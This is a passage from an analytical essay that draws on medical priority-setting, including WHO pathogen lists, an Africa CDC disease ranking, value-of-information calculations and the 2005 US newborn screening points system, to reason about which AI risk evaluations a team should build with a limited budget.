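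The 2024 results also show that the earlier cut-offs were fragile. Plague and hantaviruses, which the 2017 panel removed, are now priorities, and so is the virus that causes severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome, which was dropped from the list in 2018. Rift Valley fever, which the 2018 panel kept, is now a prototype but not a priority. The lists aren't strictly comparable, because the 2024 review also covered diseases that WHO had previously considered outside the programme, such as influenza and HIV.

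The broader approach makes choosing harder. WHO named more than 30 priority pathogens in 2024, up from eight entries in 2018, and its list doesn't rank them. The list is little help to a funder who can support work on only one pathogen.

### An African ranking that kept MCDA

Other health bodies still rank individual diseases. *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective* reports that a committee in France reviewed the available methods and chose MCDA. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, used it to rank diseases for Eastern Africa.

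*Prioritisation and risk ranking of epidemic-prone diseases for emergency preparedness and response* (Kamara, Guyassa and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop held in Comoros in May 2023, where 28 experts scored 22 diseases from 1 to 4 on 19 equally weighted criteria. The team multiplied each disease's average score for epidemic potential by its average for severity to get a risk score. Ebola ranked first with 12.7, followed by Marburg with 11.8 and cholera with 11.1. The team reported preparedness separately, so readers can see that Crimean-Congo fever, with a score of 8.2, poses less risk than Ebola but that the region is less prepared for it.

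Multiplying suits these two criteria, although the product can't be zero because the scale starts at 1. The levels are also very broad. A score of 3 for the chance that a pathogen will circulate in Africa within five years covers probabilities from 10% to 90%.

Kamara and colleagues report that a sensitivity analysis found no statistically significant differences, but they don't say what they varied. With only 28 experts, a ranking could be quite unstable even if no difference reached significance. They acknowledge that equal weights may have made the results less precise and that recent outbreaks of COVID-19 and Ebola may have influenced the scores. The candidates also came mainly from outbreaks reported between 2019 and 2022, so the list favoured recent threats before anyone scored them. An AI team that took its candidates from a database of incidents would have the same problem.

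Unlike WHO, Africa CDC scored "unknown disease" as an option. It got 7.4 for risk, the same as dengue and just outside the top ten. That score is hard to interpret because the experts disagreed widely about the epidemic potential of an unknown disease, and because the average describes a typical one, whereas planners worry about the rare one that spreads fast and kills many people.

Its preparedness score of 1.6 is more useful. It was the lowest of all 22, and the experts largely agreed on it. People can judge how ready they are for something new even if they can't say how dangerous it will be. An AI team could leave "unknown risk" out of its ranking and ask how quickly it could build a test for a new risk.

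### Families of AI evaluations

For AI, a useful family would be a group of risks whose tests share parts, such as a simulated computer network, a pool of participants or a way of marking answers. The 24 groups that Saeri and colleagues used wouldn't work, because they are based on the type of harm, not the kind of test needed.

Manipulation and emotional dependence might form a family. A study like Google DeepMind's on manipulation could look for dependence if it had a longer follow-up and different measures. Suppose a team builds the dependence evaluation first, and what it learns raises the chance of a valid manipulation test from 50% to 70%. The multiplied score for manipulation then rises from 0.126 to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.176. The team could add the extra 0.050 to the dependence evaluation's own score of 0.230, but only if someone later builds the manipulation test.

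The best prototype for a family of risks may not be the most dangerous one in it. Researchers can work with the smallpox virus only in special facilities, so WHO chose monkeypox and vaccinia as prototypes for its family. Vaccinia needs less strict containment, and immunity to it also protects against its relatives. Similarly, an outside team that can't get the classified data for a nuclear evaluation might start with a related engineering task that doesn't need them, provided the results carry over.

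That condition is the weakest part of the analogy. Viruses in a family share structures because they have common ancestors, so researchers have reason to expect that one drug might work against several. AI risks have no common ancestry, and two tests that look alike may measure different abilities. Even in biology the approach has limits. WHO chose no prototypes for bacteria because each priority pathogen was too distinctive. It needed four for the flaviviruses, partly because different mosquitoes and ticks spread them.

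Evaluators could check a proposed family of risks by running two of its tests on the same models. If the models that do well on one test do badly on the other, evaluators should treat the risks separately. A high correlation is weaker evidence for grouping the risks together, because more capable models tend to do better on most tests.

A team that already has a simulated network or a pool of participants could build a test for an unlisted risk sooner than a team starting from nothing, but someone has to notice the risk first. WHO combines its research on pathogen families with surveillance for new pathogens. The closest equivalents to that surveillance for AI are incident reports and open-ended testing, in which people look for harmful behaviour without a fixed list of what to find. When either reveals a new risk, the team can add an evaluation for it to the list and score it with the others.

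## From a ranking to a budget

A ranking shows which proposals a team values most, but not which ones it should build with the staff and money it has. In the worked example, the multiplied scores were 0.230 for emotional dependence, 0.154 for cyberattack assistance and 0.126 for manipulation. Suppose these evaluations would take 16, 8 and 8 person-months respectively, and the team is limited to 16 person-months rather than to one evaluation. If it works down the ranking, it will use all its time on emotional dependence, but it could build the other two in the same time for a combined score of 0.280.

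### Choosing a set of evaluations

A common shortcut is to rank proposals by score per person-month. Cyberattack assistance gets 0.0193, manipulation 0.0158 and emotional dependence 0.0144, so the team correctly picks the first two. But the shortcut can fail when the chosen proposals leave part of the budget unused. If the manipulation evaluation took nine months instead of eight, the team would build only the cyberattack evaluation, which scores 0.154, and have eight months left that it couldn't use. Building the emotional dependence evaluation instead would score 0.230. With a short list, it is safer to compare every combination that fits the budget. Ten proposals make 1,024 combinations, which a spreadsheet can handle.

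Adding up the scores of several evaluations makes sense only if a worthless evaluation scores zero. Multiplied scores meet this condition, but additive totals don't. The biology quiz has an additive total of 72 points, so three such quizzes would total 216 points, more than the 194 for the three useful evaluations. If each quiz took a month to write, a team that maximised points would spend the whole year writing quizzes.

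An evaluation's score and the work it requires can also depend on which others the team builds. In the earlier example, building the dependence evaluation first raised the manipulation score to 0.176. Suppose it would also cut the work on manipulation from eight months to four, because the team could reuse its pool of participants. With a budget of 20 person-months, the team could then build both for a total score of 0.406. If it estimated the work for each proposal separately, it would miss this option and reach only 0.280.

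### Whether cost belongs among the criteria

Some teams treat cost as another criterion, with its own score and weight. Each proposal then gets a single total, and anyone can see how much its cost lowered that total. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* (Zamora, Garrison and colleagues, 2021) describes several health models that do this. One, based on the criteria used in Ontario, includes costs alongside clinical impact, feasibility and consistency with social and ethical values.

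The main objection is that a fixed weight on cost can't reflect opportunity cost, the value of what the team could have built instead, because the weight doesn't depend on what else is on the list. In the example, the dependence evaluation takes eight months more than the cyberattack evaluation. The team could use those eight months to produce the manipulation evaluation, so their opportunity cost is 0.126. If nobody had proposed a manipulation evaluation and the team had no other use for the time, the eight months would have no opportunity cost, and emotional dependence would be the right choice.

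Campillo-Artero and colleagues add that accounts don't show opportunity cost. When an ambulance service buys a vehicle, the price is a transfer of assets, and the true cost is the value the vehicle loses when it changes hands. Running it also takes the time of a crew who could be doing something else. Similarly, an AI team that buys computers for one evaluation and can reuse them for the next shouldn't charge the full price to the first.

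Marsh and colleagues make two arguments against scoring cost. One is that a health system with a fixed budget funds a new treatment by giving up benefits to other patients, so the relevant cost is those lost benefits rather than what the people doing the scoring say they would pay. The two can differ widely. Zamora and colleagues report that the English health service used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its quality, while the British government put people's willingness to pay at £60,000. At £60,000, a treatment costing £40,000 per QALY seems well worth buying, but if the health service can buy a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, funding the treatment means giving up 1.33 QALYs for every one gained.

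Their second argument is that people can't give a meaningful weight to a vague cost criterion. Taken literally, the weights in the German heart sensor appraisal mean that participants valued a major improvement in effectiveness about one and a half times as much as the whole range of budget effects, from a "substantial" saving to a "substantial" extra cost. Nobody had specified either amount.

Marsh and colleagues recommend leaving economic criteria out of the MCDA, using it to build a fuller measure of benefit, and then comparing that benefit with what the money could achieve elsewhere. A team can make this comparison by weighing up different sets of evaluations that fit its budget. Campillo-Artero and colleagues point out that analysts must then judge the displaced services on all the same criteria as the new one. If building a cyberattack test means nobody maintains last year's tests,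 the team should score that maintenance as another option.

Zamora and colleagues tried to reconcile MCDA with its closest rival in health economics, augmented cost-effectiveness analysis. This method starts from the cost per QALY and adds considerations the standard analysis leaves out, such as fairness or the value of hope, by converting them into equivalent amounts of health. They showed mathematically that the two methods respond similarly to changes in income, treatment costs and the severity of disease if two conditions hold. First, all the criteria must separate into two groups, health and the consumption that money pays for. Second, health and consumption must be independent or complements, so that having more to spend doesn't make people value a gain in health less.

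This agreement is limited, because the exchange rates between money and health move in the same direction under both methods, but two committees could still fund different drugs. OHE, the British research organisation where two of the paper's four authors worked, goes further, calling the methods equivalent under reasonable assumptions. The finding also doesn't support using cost as a criterion, which Zamora and colleagues reject for new medicines. A new drug's price can depend on the assessment, so including it would defeat the purpose of assessing what the drug is worth.

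AI evaluators have no equivalent of the QALY, but they can likewise measure benefit separately from effort, using the multiplied score for benefit and person-months for effort.

### What a test result is worth

The main alternative to scoring is to calculate the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of before. Health researchers proposed it partly because they were dissatisfied with how funders choose studies. According to *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015), funders mostly rely on consensus among experts and other interested groups, which tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. More objective measures, such as the burden of a disease, show how big a problem is but not whether a study would help solve it.

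For a decision that aims to keep losses low, the formula is

value of information = min E[L(a)] − Σ P(r) × min E[L(a) | r]

Here *a* is an action, L(a) is the loss it causes, E is the expected value and *r* is a possible test result. The first term is the expected loss from the best action without the test. The second is the average expected loss from the best action after each result, weighted by the probability of each result.

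Suppose a company can release a model as it is or add safeguards first. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units. Adding safeguards causes a loss of 15 units but prevents all the harm. A test flags 80% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.8) and clears 90% of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.9).

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%, releasing it without a test has an expected loss of 10. That is less than the 15 for safeguards, so the company would release it. With the test, there are two possibilities:

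- The test flags the model, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The chance of danger is now 47%, so the company adds safeguards and pays 15.
- The test clears the model, with a probability of 0.83. The chance of danger is now 2.4%, so the company releases it and has an expected loss of 2.4.

The expected loss with the test is 0.17 × 15 + 0.83 × 2.41 = 4.55. The test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 4.55, so it is worth 5.45.

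If the chance of danger is 50%, the company should add safeguards without testing, because the loss from safeguards is 15 and the expected loss from releasing the model without them is 50. Even if the model passes the test, the chance of danger is still 18%, so releasing it without safeguards would have an expected loss of 18, which is still more than 15. The test is therefore worth nothing, because no result would change the decision.

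| Chance of danger | Best choice without a test | Value of this test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 | 0.85 |
| 5% | Release | 1.98 | 4.25 |
| 10% | Release | 5.45 | 8.50 |
| 15% | Either | 8.93 | 12.75 |
| 30% | Add safeguards | 4.35 | 10.50 |
| 50% | Add safeguards | 0 | 7.50 |

The test is worth most at 15%, where the company has no reason to prefer one choice over the other. It is worth nothing below about 2% or above about 44%. The company should therefore test the 10% risk and spend its money on safeguards for the 50% one, even though a ranking by likelihood or expected harm would put the 50% risk first. A better test, with a sensitivity of 0.9, would be worth 2.5 at a 50% chance of danger, because the company could trust a negative result enough to skip the safeguards.

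The multiplied scores are a rough version of this calculation. In the 10% case, severity times likelihood times the chance of catching a dangerous model is 100 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 8, which is the harm the test prevents. The full calculation also subtracts the 2.55 that the company expects to spend on safeguards, just over half of it on false alarms. The test changes the company's decision 17% of the time, but 80% of the time if the model is dangerous. The multiplied score uses the second figure, so the team should ask experts how likely the result is to change the decision if the harm is real.

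Some tests inform many decisions. In medicine, according to *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials*, analysts multiply a study's value per patient by the number of patients who could benefit, then subtract its cost. A company that could use the same test on four similar models might get up to four times the value from it. Analysts can also estimate the value of learning about one uncertain quantity at a time, which helps them choose the type of study. An AI team that is unsure how much a model helps attackers and how many attackers would use it could use these estimates to decide which question to study first.

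### What the calculation needs

*Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), the first of two ISPOR reports on the method, sets out the steps. Analysts define the decision, build a model of what follows from each choice and give each uncertain input a probability distribution. They run the model many times with different input values, then calculate what perfect information would be worth and whether a particular study would repay its cost. The result won't reflect uncertainty about any input they leave out of these runs.

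Medicine has disease models that make this possible. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* compares 24 designs for a trial of an online programme to help people keep weight off. The researchers drew 3,000 sets of inputs for an existing model of diabetes prevention and simulated 3,000 outcomes for each design. AI evaluators have no comparable model linking a test score to attacks, injuries or deaths.

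They also rarely know how accurate their tests are. Measuring sensitivity requires examples of models known to be dangerous, and there may be none for a harm that hasn't happened yet. Losses are difficult to estimate too, especially when one choice risks damage to an election and the other delays a useful product. Someone still has to express both losses in the same unit, which requires the same value judgements that people make through weights in MCDA.

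Even health researchers sometimes have to invent inputs. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* warns that the estimates are only as credible as the model and probabilities behind them. It had so little evidence on the long-term costs and effects of one health outcome that it used values chosen to make sure the answer wasn't zero. That was reasonable for demonstrating a calculation method, but it shows that a precise result can come from made-up numbers. Value of information analysis is also rare in some fields. The systematic review *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found only three published examples.

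In *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?*, an editorial on the ISPOR reports, Fleurence and Selby describe how the two approaches can overlap. Expert panels often consider the burden of a disease, variation in medical practice and how likely doctors are to adopt a new treatment, and researchers have also built these criteria into formal value-of-information models.

An AI team can use this reasoning without the full model by asking what the company would do with no test, and whether any plausible result would change that. In the example, the test has some value if the chance of danger is between 2% and 44%, so the team needs only a rough estimate to know whether to consider it. The value of a perfect test is also an upper limit on the value of any real test. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, about trials of alcohol treatment for people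 with HIV in East Africa, notes that a new trial can't be worthwhile unless perfect information would have some value. At a 1% chance of danger, even a perfect test is worth only 0.85, so the team can reject any test that costs more than that without estimating its accuracy.

### A biology quiz and a laboratory trial

Two ways of testing whether AI helps people misuse biology show how much the type of test matters. A quiz measures what a model knows. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the quiz couldn't show whether a beginner with access to such a model could do the laboratory work.

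Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, all the participants worked alone in a laboratory, using harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

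Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced success or more than doubled it. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though this difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

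The trial had less power than its designers intended because so few people in either group finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Statistical power takes the place of sensitivity in the value-of-information formula. Suppose that a model counts as dangerous if it doubles the odds, that the chance of this is 10%, and that the company adds safeguards only after a statistically significant result. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and the same costs as before, a trial with 36% power is worth 2.4. With the 90% power the researchers had aimed for, it would be worth 7.0. A sensible company would consider the whole range of estimates, not only whether the result was significant, so the loss from low power would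 probably be smaller.

A serious quiz isn't necessarily cheaper to build than a trial:

| | Biology quiz | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to create or run | About $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, $2.9 million for LAB-Bench | $1.9 million |
| Testing a later model | Run the same questions again | Observe people using it for weeks |
| What it measures | The model's answers | What people achieve with the model's help |
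| Main weakness | High scores don't show practical danger | Few successes make the result imprecise |

METR provides the cost figures and says that talent, especially for running operations, limits these trials more than money does. This trial took four people's dedicated work for over a year, or at least 48 person-months, which is three times the whole budget in the worked example. A team that counted only dollars would underestimate how much other work the trial displaces. But most of the trial's costs were fixed, so testing a second model with the participants already recruited would add relatively little.

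The value-of-information formula can also show when a quiz has become too easy to be useful. Suppose every dangerous model passes the quiz. If half of harmless models pass too, the quiz is worth 1.75 in the 10% example. Once more than about 63% of harmless models pass, the quiz is worth nothing for this decision, because even a model that passes is less likely to be dangerous than the 15% at which safeguards become worthwhile.

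The trial answers a question that the quiz can't, but only for beginners and for models that are now well over a year old. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case. The kind of task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based biology tasks, beginners with AI did better than beginners with only the internet, and even outperformed experts.

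We have an unusually good record of how much the trial changed people's minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the result. Their median predictions were 12% success for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, so most expected AI to help far more than it did. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

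The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial provided information, but a lower estimate is useful in a decision only if somebody acts differently because of it.

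Their answers about a future trial make it possible to sketch such a decision. If a repeat in 2026 found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI still made no large difference. Suppose that an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and that a safeguard costing $2.5 billion would halve the risk. At the lower risk, the safeguard would prevent an expected $1.5 billion of damage, which isn't enough to justify buying it. At the higher risk, it would prevent $3.5 billion, which is $1 billion more than it costs. If there is a one in ten chance that the trial finds the larger effect, the trial is worth 0.1 × $1 billion, or $100 million, about 50 times what the first trial cost. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, it would be worth buying at either risk, so the trial would have no value for this decision.

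METR proposes using both kinds of test. Companies would run quizzes on every new model, and a separate programme of trials, perhaps two a year, would check what the quiz scores mean in practice. If a trial found a problem after release, the company could tighten its safeguards. This works only if the company can still control the model and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, so a trial that ends after the release is too late to change the decision to publish.

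## Scoring frameworks in medicine that failed

A cheap test is worth building only if somebody can use the result. In 2005 the American College of Medical Genetics recommended that every US state test newborns for a list of conditions. It had scored candidate conditions partly on how easily laboratories could detect them. This is probably the closest medical parallel to choosing AI evaluations, because the College was also choosing tests, often for poorly understood conditions.

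Hospitals' risk priority numbers failed mainly because of faulty arithmetic. The models that could favour a placebo failed because they added scores that depend on one another. The College's system had faults at nearly every step, from choosing the criteria to using the result, and it shaped a programme that tests about four million babies a year.

### One blood spot, dozens of diseases

In newborn screening, a nurse takes a few drops of blood from the baby's heel, and a laboratory tests the blood for signs of inherited disease. American states began these programmes in the 1960s with phenylketonuria (PKU), which causes severe intellectual disability unless the child starts a special diet before symptoms appear. Because the diet works well, most states test every baby for PKU without asking the parents.

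For decades, adding another disease to newborn screening meant adding more equipment. Tandem mass spectrometry removed that limit by measuring many substances in one blood spot, which lets a laboratory look for dozens of metabolic diseases in a single run (multiplex testing). *Expanding Newborn Screening* (Moyer, Calonge and colleagues, 2008) describes how the deaths of children with undiagnosed MCADD, a disorder that can make going without food fatal, inspired campaigns for the machines. Once a state had one, advocates argued that it might as well test for everything the machine could detect.

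In 2005 some states required newborn screening for only three conditions and others for as many as 43, according to the President's Council on Bioethics' *The Changing Moral Focus of Newborn Screening* (2008). The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) had asked the College to propose a single national list.

In 1968, WHO had already published Wilson and Jungner's ten criteria for choosing which diseases to screen for. They include an accepted treatment and an adequate understanding of how the disease develops, but they don't define terms such as "an important health problem". Botkin (2009) argues in *Assessing the New Criteria for Newborn Screening* that states interpreted the criteria so broadly that they barely worked as criteria. A points system offered a way to hold every condition to the same standard.

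### Nineteen criteria and 2,100 points

The College's working group considered 84 conditions. It wrote its own criteria and decided how many points a condition could earn on each, up to a total of 2,100:

| Condition (700 points) | Test (700 points) | Treatment and management (700 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early treatment helps the child: 200 | A sensitive and specific test exists: 200 | Treatment prevents the harm: 200 |
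| Early treatment prevents death: 100 | One test detects several conditions: 200 | Treatment is simple to manage: 200 |
| Early detection helps family and society: 100 | Needs only a blood spot or a simple check: 100 | Many providers can confirm the diagnosis: 100 |
| The condition is common: 100 | Staff can run over 200 tests a day: 50 | Many providers can give acute care: 100 |
| The untreated disease is severe: 100 | Costs under $1 per condition: 50 | Treatment is widely available: 50 |
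| Symptoms don't show in the first 48 hours: 100 | Finds several markers of the condition: 50 | Treatment is inexpensive: 50 |
| | The same markers reveal other conditions: 50 | |

Many of the scoring anchors were clear. For example, conditions that affect more than one baby in 5,000 got the top score for frequency.

The maximum score for each criterion acted as its weight. Multiplex detection had a weight of 200/2,100, or about 0.10, twice the weight given to how common the disease was. The points assigned to each level also reflected value judgements. A treatment scored 200 points if it prevented all the harm, 100 if it prevented most of it and 50 if it prevented some. Going from "most" to "all" therefore added as many points as going from no proven effect to "most".

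Nearly 300 experts, clinicians and consumers then gave 3,949 ratings, an average of 47 per condition. The College put conditions with at least 1,200 points in a high-scoring group, those with 1,000 to 1,199 in a middle group and the rest in a low group.

In a second stage, specialists in each disease checked a fact sheet on the published evidence. The College then moved six of the 35 conditions on its provisional core list to a secondary list. In the end, it recommended 29 core and 25 secondary conditions, rejected 27 others, and postponed a decision on three infections.

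### What convenience was worth

A condition earned 200 points if the laboratory could detect it with the same test as other conditions. Clear scientific evidence that early treatment helps the child also earned 200, and preventing death earned only 100. A condition that had this evidence but needed its own test would therefore tie with an otherwise identical condition that lacked the evidence but could be detected with a shared test.

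The system also counted convenience more than once. A condition earned another 50 points if its markers also revealed other conditions. Testing for many conditions in one run also makes it easier to keep the cost of each below $1, which earned 50 more points.

Moyer and colleagues complain that the system seemed to give testing technology at least as much weight as the health benefits of early detection. The points support this complaint, since the test could earn 700, while the three criteria that most directly concern health benefits (how well treatment works, whether starting early helps and whether it prevents death) could earn 500 in total. Even without the 200 points for accuracy, which every screening programme needs, the test could earn as many points as those three criteria. The three criteria also overlap, so the College counted some health benefits more than once.

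The system fails Morton's treacle test, meaning that something useless can outscore something useful. A disease with no effective treatment would lose 300 points in the first column of the table and 500 in the third, but it could keep the remaining 1,300, which is enough for the high-scoring group. A real disease might never reach that upper limit, but it shows that the total alone couldn't keep untreatable diseases off the list.

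The system also does badly on the smallpox test, because a disease that no baby has would lose only the 100 points awarded for being common. One of the secondary conditions, a disorder of fat metabolism called DE-RED, comes close. The President's Council on Bioethics notes that doctors had reported only one case, and that nobody knew how accurate the test was or whether any treatment would work. The lowest score on the secondary list was 1,001, so DE-RED must have earned at least 48% of the available points.

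As a safeguard, the College required a condition to have an available treatment and a well-understood natural history to join the core list. But a high-scoring condition that failed this requirement went on the secondary list if a multiplex test could detect it. The College wanted states to report results for both lists to doctors and families, so failing the requirement changed little for families except which list the condition was on.

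The College had a better reason for listing 20 of the 25 secondary conditions, because laboratories couldn't diagnose certain core conditions precisely without also finding those 20. The other five, including DE-RED, were on the list only because the machine could detect them. Laboratories could have set the machine to look only for chosen conditions, but the College recommended recording everything the machine could measure, partly to make the most of the technology.

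The availability of tests also determined most of what the College left out. Of the 30 conditions on neither list, 23 were excluded only because no reliable test existed. Four rare storage diseases, including Krabbe and Pompe, scored between 447 and 707 because they lacked both a good test and an effective treatment. A new multiplex test could have added up to 700 points to each score, raising the lowest to as much as 1,147, without any progress in treatment.

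### Opinion in place of evidence

Moyer and colleagues wrote on behalf of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which reviews the evidence on preventive care and recommends a service only if at least fair evidence shows a net benefit. They object most to where the College got its scores. The survey went mainly to disease experts, screening specialists and advocates of screening. Selected experts then added unsystematic literature reviews, and the College invited no specialists in evidence reviews.

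A large survey doesn't make up for a shortage of cases. If forty-seven people rate a disease that doctors have seen only a handful of times, most of them are guessing or repeating what they have heard. Averaging their answers makes the score look precise, but it is still based on those few cases.

In the second stage, two specialists graded the evidence for each condition from level 1, for well-designed trials or diagnostic studies, to level 4, for expert opinion, case reports and reasoning from basic principles. For many conditions, at least one of them rated the evidence as weak, at level 3 or 4. Their grades differed by more than one level for 12 of the 29 core conditions, although the College had defined the levels clearly and both specialists were judging the same literature.

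Moyer and colleagues estimate that most of the core conditions would get the Task Force's grade for insufficient evidence and only a few would earn a recommendation. They admit doing no full evidence reviews of their own, so their estimate is itself expert opinion. They also had an institutional interest, since one of their complaints is that the College gave the Task Force no role.

Better evidence comes from Britain, where researchers systematically reviewed the evidence on screening for metabolic diseases in 2004. They concluded that it supported testing for only two of the diseases that tandem mass spectrometry can detect, PKU and MCADD. The President's Council on Bioethics says that the College had the same evidence a year later, when it put 20 such diseases on its core list and 22 on its secondary list. The British researchers also considered cost-effectiveness, and missing evidence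 doesn't prove that a test is useless. But the difference between 2 diseases and 42 shows how much the method of judging the evidence can matter.

Errors were harder to correct because HRSA did not open a 60-day public comment period on the detailed report until months after the recommendations had become public and advocacy groups had endorsed them. By November 2008, every state was testing for at least 26 of the 29 core conditions.

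### Results that nobody could use

Wisconsin had already shown what could go wrong. In 2000 the state began testing babies for 2-MBG, a metabolic disorder with only five known cases worldwide. Some of those patients had seizures or severe developmental delay, while others had no symptoms. Over the next six years, the state found 27 babies with 2-MBG, all but one from Hmong families.

Doctors put most of the babies on a low-protein diet with a supplement, and some families followed it more closely than others. By 2007 all the children were healthy. Nobody could tell whether the diet had protected them or they had never needed it. The College nevertheless put 2-MBG on its secondary list, and by November 2008, 43 states were testing for it.

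False alarms are a problem even for diseases that doctors understand. Suppose a disease affects one baby in 50,000, and a test catches every case but also wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy babies. Among four million births, it would find 80 sick babies and flag about 800 healthy ones. Botkin says tests for uncommon conditions typically produce 10 to 50 false positives for each true one. Some parents stay anxious for months or years after learning their child is healthy. For PKU, the benefit to the sick children far outweighs this harm, but when a disease has no treatment, screening may have no benefit to outweigh it.

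A test can also look promising and turn out not to help. Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, seemed ideal for early screening because the tumour releases recognisable chemicals. Doctors in several countries were enthusiastic, but two carefully designed trials found no benefit from early detection. Screening for cystic fibrosis did prove worthwhile, but showing this took a randomised trial that began in the 1980s, other studies and about 20 years of follow-up. If the College had asked experts to score the two diseases before these trials, the experts might have given them similar scores.

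Screening helps a child only if someone acts on the result. Antibiotics and vaccines greatly reduce illness and death from sickle cell disease, but several studies found that fewer than half of the children with the disease received the recommended protection. Botkin suggests that a state might do more good by improving this follow-up than by adding new tests. The College's system could not compare these options because it scored only new and existing conditions for testing.

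### How the College's supporters answered

In its report, the College acknowledged that published evidence hadn't kept up with new technology, and said this was why it had relied so heavily on expert opinion. This argument has some merit for very rare diseases. Even a specialist centre sees only a few patients, so a large randomised trial may be impossible unless screening finds more of them.

R. Rodney Howell, a paediatrician on the committee that supervised the report, defended the expansion in 2006 in reply to a paper by Botkin and others. According to the President's Council on Bioethics, he argued that critics had also opposed PKU testing, yet it had given a generation of people with the disease normal intelligence. He accepted that some treatments had not been tested in controlled trials. But if untreated babies faced death or grave illness and a treatment had some effect, he thought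 no prudent doctor would withhold information about it from the family.

This is a good argument for testing for a severe disease with a plausible treatment. It doesn't justify giving 200 points to multiplex detection, or putting a disease with one known case on a national list. PKU is also a favourable comparison, because its treatment works far better than the treatments for many of the conditions the College added.

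Other supporters wanted to count more kinds of benefit. An early diagnosis can spare parents years of searching for an explanation, warn them before they have another child and help researchers find patients to study. The College gave up to 100 points for benefits to family and society. Botkin accepts that these benefits are real but argues that they can't justify testing a baby without the parents' consent. He adds that researchers had no national registry to collect the data, so the research couldn't yet happen on the scale supporters imagined.

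The list almost certainly helped some children. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that if every state had used it in 2006, they would have identified 6,439 affected children instead of 4,370, a rise of 47%. The President's Council reports 32%, which is the additional children's share of the new total. The estimate counts diagnoses, not children whose health improved, and nobody knows how many of those children would have become ill without treatment.

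The criticism therefore shows that the points couldn't justify the list, but not that the list did more harm than good. Botkin himself says the College's basic criteria follow the tradition of Wilson and Jungner. He also co-wrote the paper by Moyer and colleagues, so the two critiques aren't independent.

### What replaced the points

A federal advisory committee on heritable disorders endorsed the College's list in 2005, but by 2008 it had committed to a systematic evidence review of every newly nominated condition. Moyer and colleagues strongly supported this change. According to *The History of and Advances in Newborn Screening*, the committee also developed a decision matrix and approved or rejected conditions after considering what doctors knew about them, whether they appeared early in life, which treatments existed and whether a reliable test could detect them.

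The national list then grew slowly. According to ACMG's fact sheet *Newborn Screening*, it had 38 core and 26 secondary conditions by 2024, up from 29 and 25 in the original report. But the new method didn't automatically remove weak choices from the old list, and many of the original conditions had never had the kind of review that new ones now needed.

The government ended the committee in 2025, while two more conditions were under review: Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which progressively weakens the muscles, and metachromatic leukodystrophy, which damages the nervous system. HRSA asked for public comments on both in August. According to HRSA's *Addition of Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy to the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel* (2025), the agency still considered evidence reports, along with the comments, but it made the recommendation itself, which outside advisers had previously done.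 The health secretary accepted both conditions on 16 December.

Duchenne also shows why a list needs regular review. In 2009 Botkin used it as an example of a disease that laboratories could detect but for which no early treatment changed the outcome. By 2025 the government cited approved therapies that it said worked best when started early. Some commenters still objected that public laboratories couldn't afford the several stages of testing. HRSA (2025) replied that states don't have to start testing at once and can set their own priorities. This addresses what states are legally required to do, but a state with a limited budget still has to decide what to give up to pay for the testing.

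Researchers still use expert ratings. *Population-Based Screening of Newborns*, a later American study, asked specialists about 46 conditions. It required a condition to reach 70% on each of three criteria (understanding of the disease, an available test and an available treatment) rather than adding up the answers. A convenient test therefore couldn't make up for the lack of a treatment, and eight conditions failed for that reason alone. Fifteen passed and became candidates for pilot studies.

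That solves the problem with adding, but it still relies on opinion. Of the 633 experts contacted, only 36 completed the survey. On average, 27 people rated each condition, and some conditions had as few as 13 raters.

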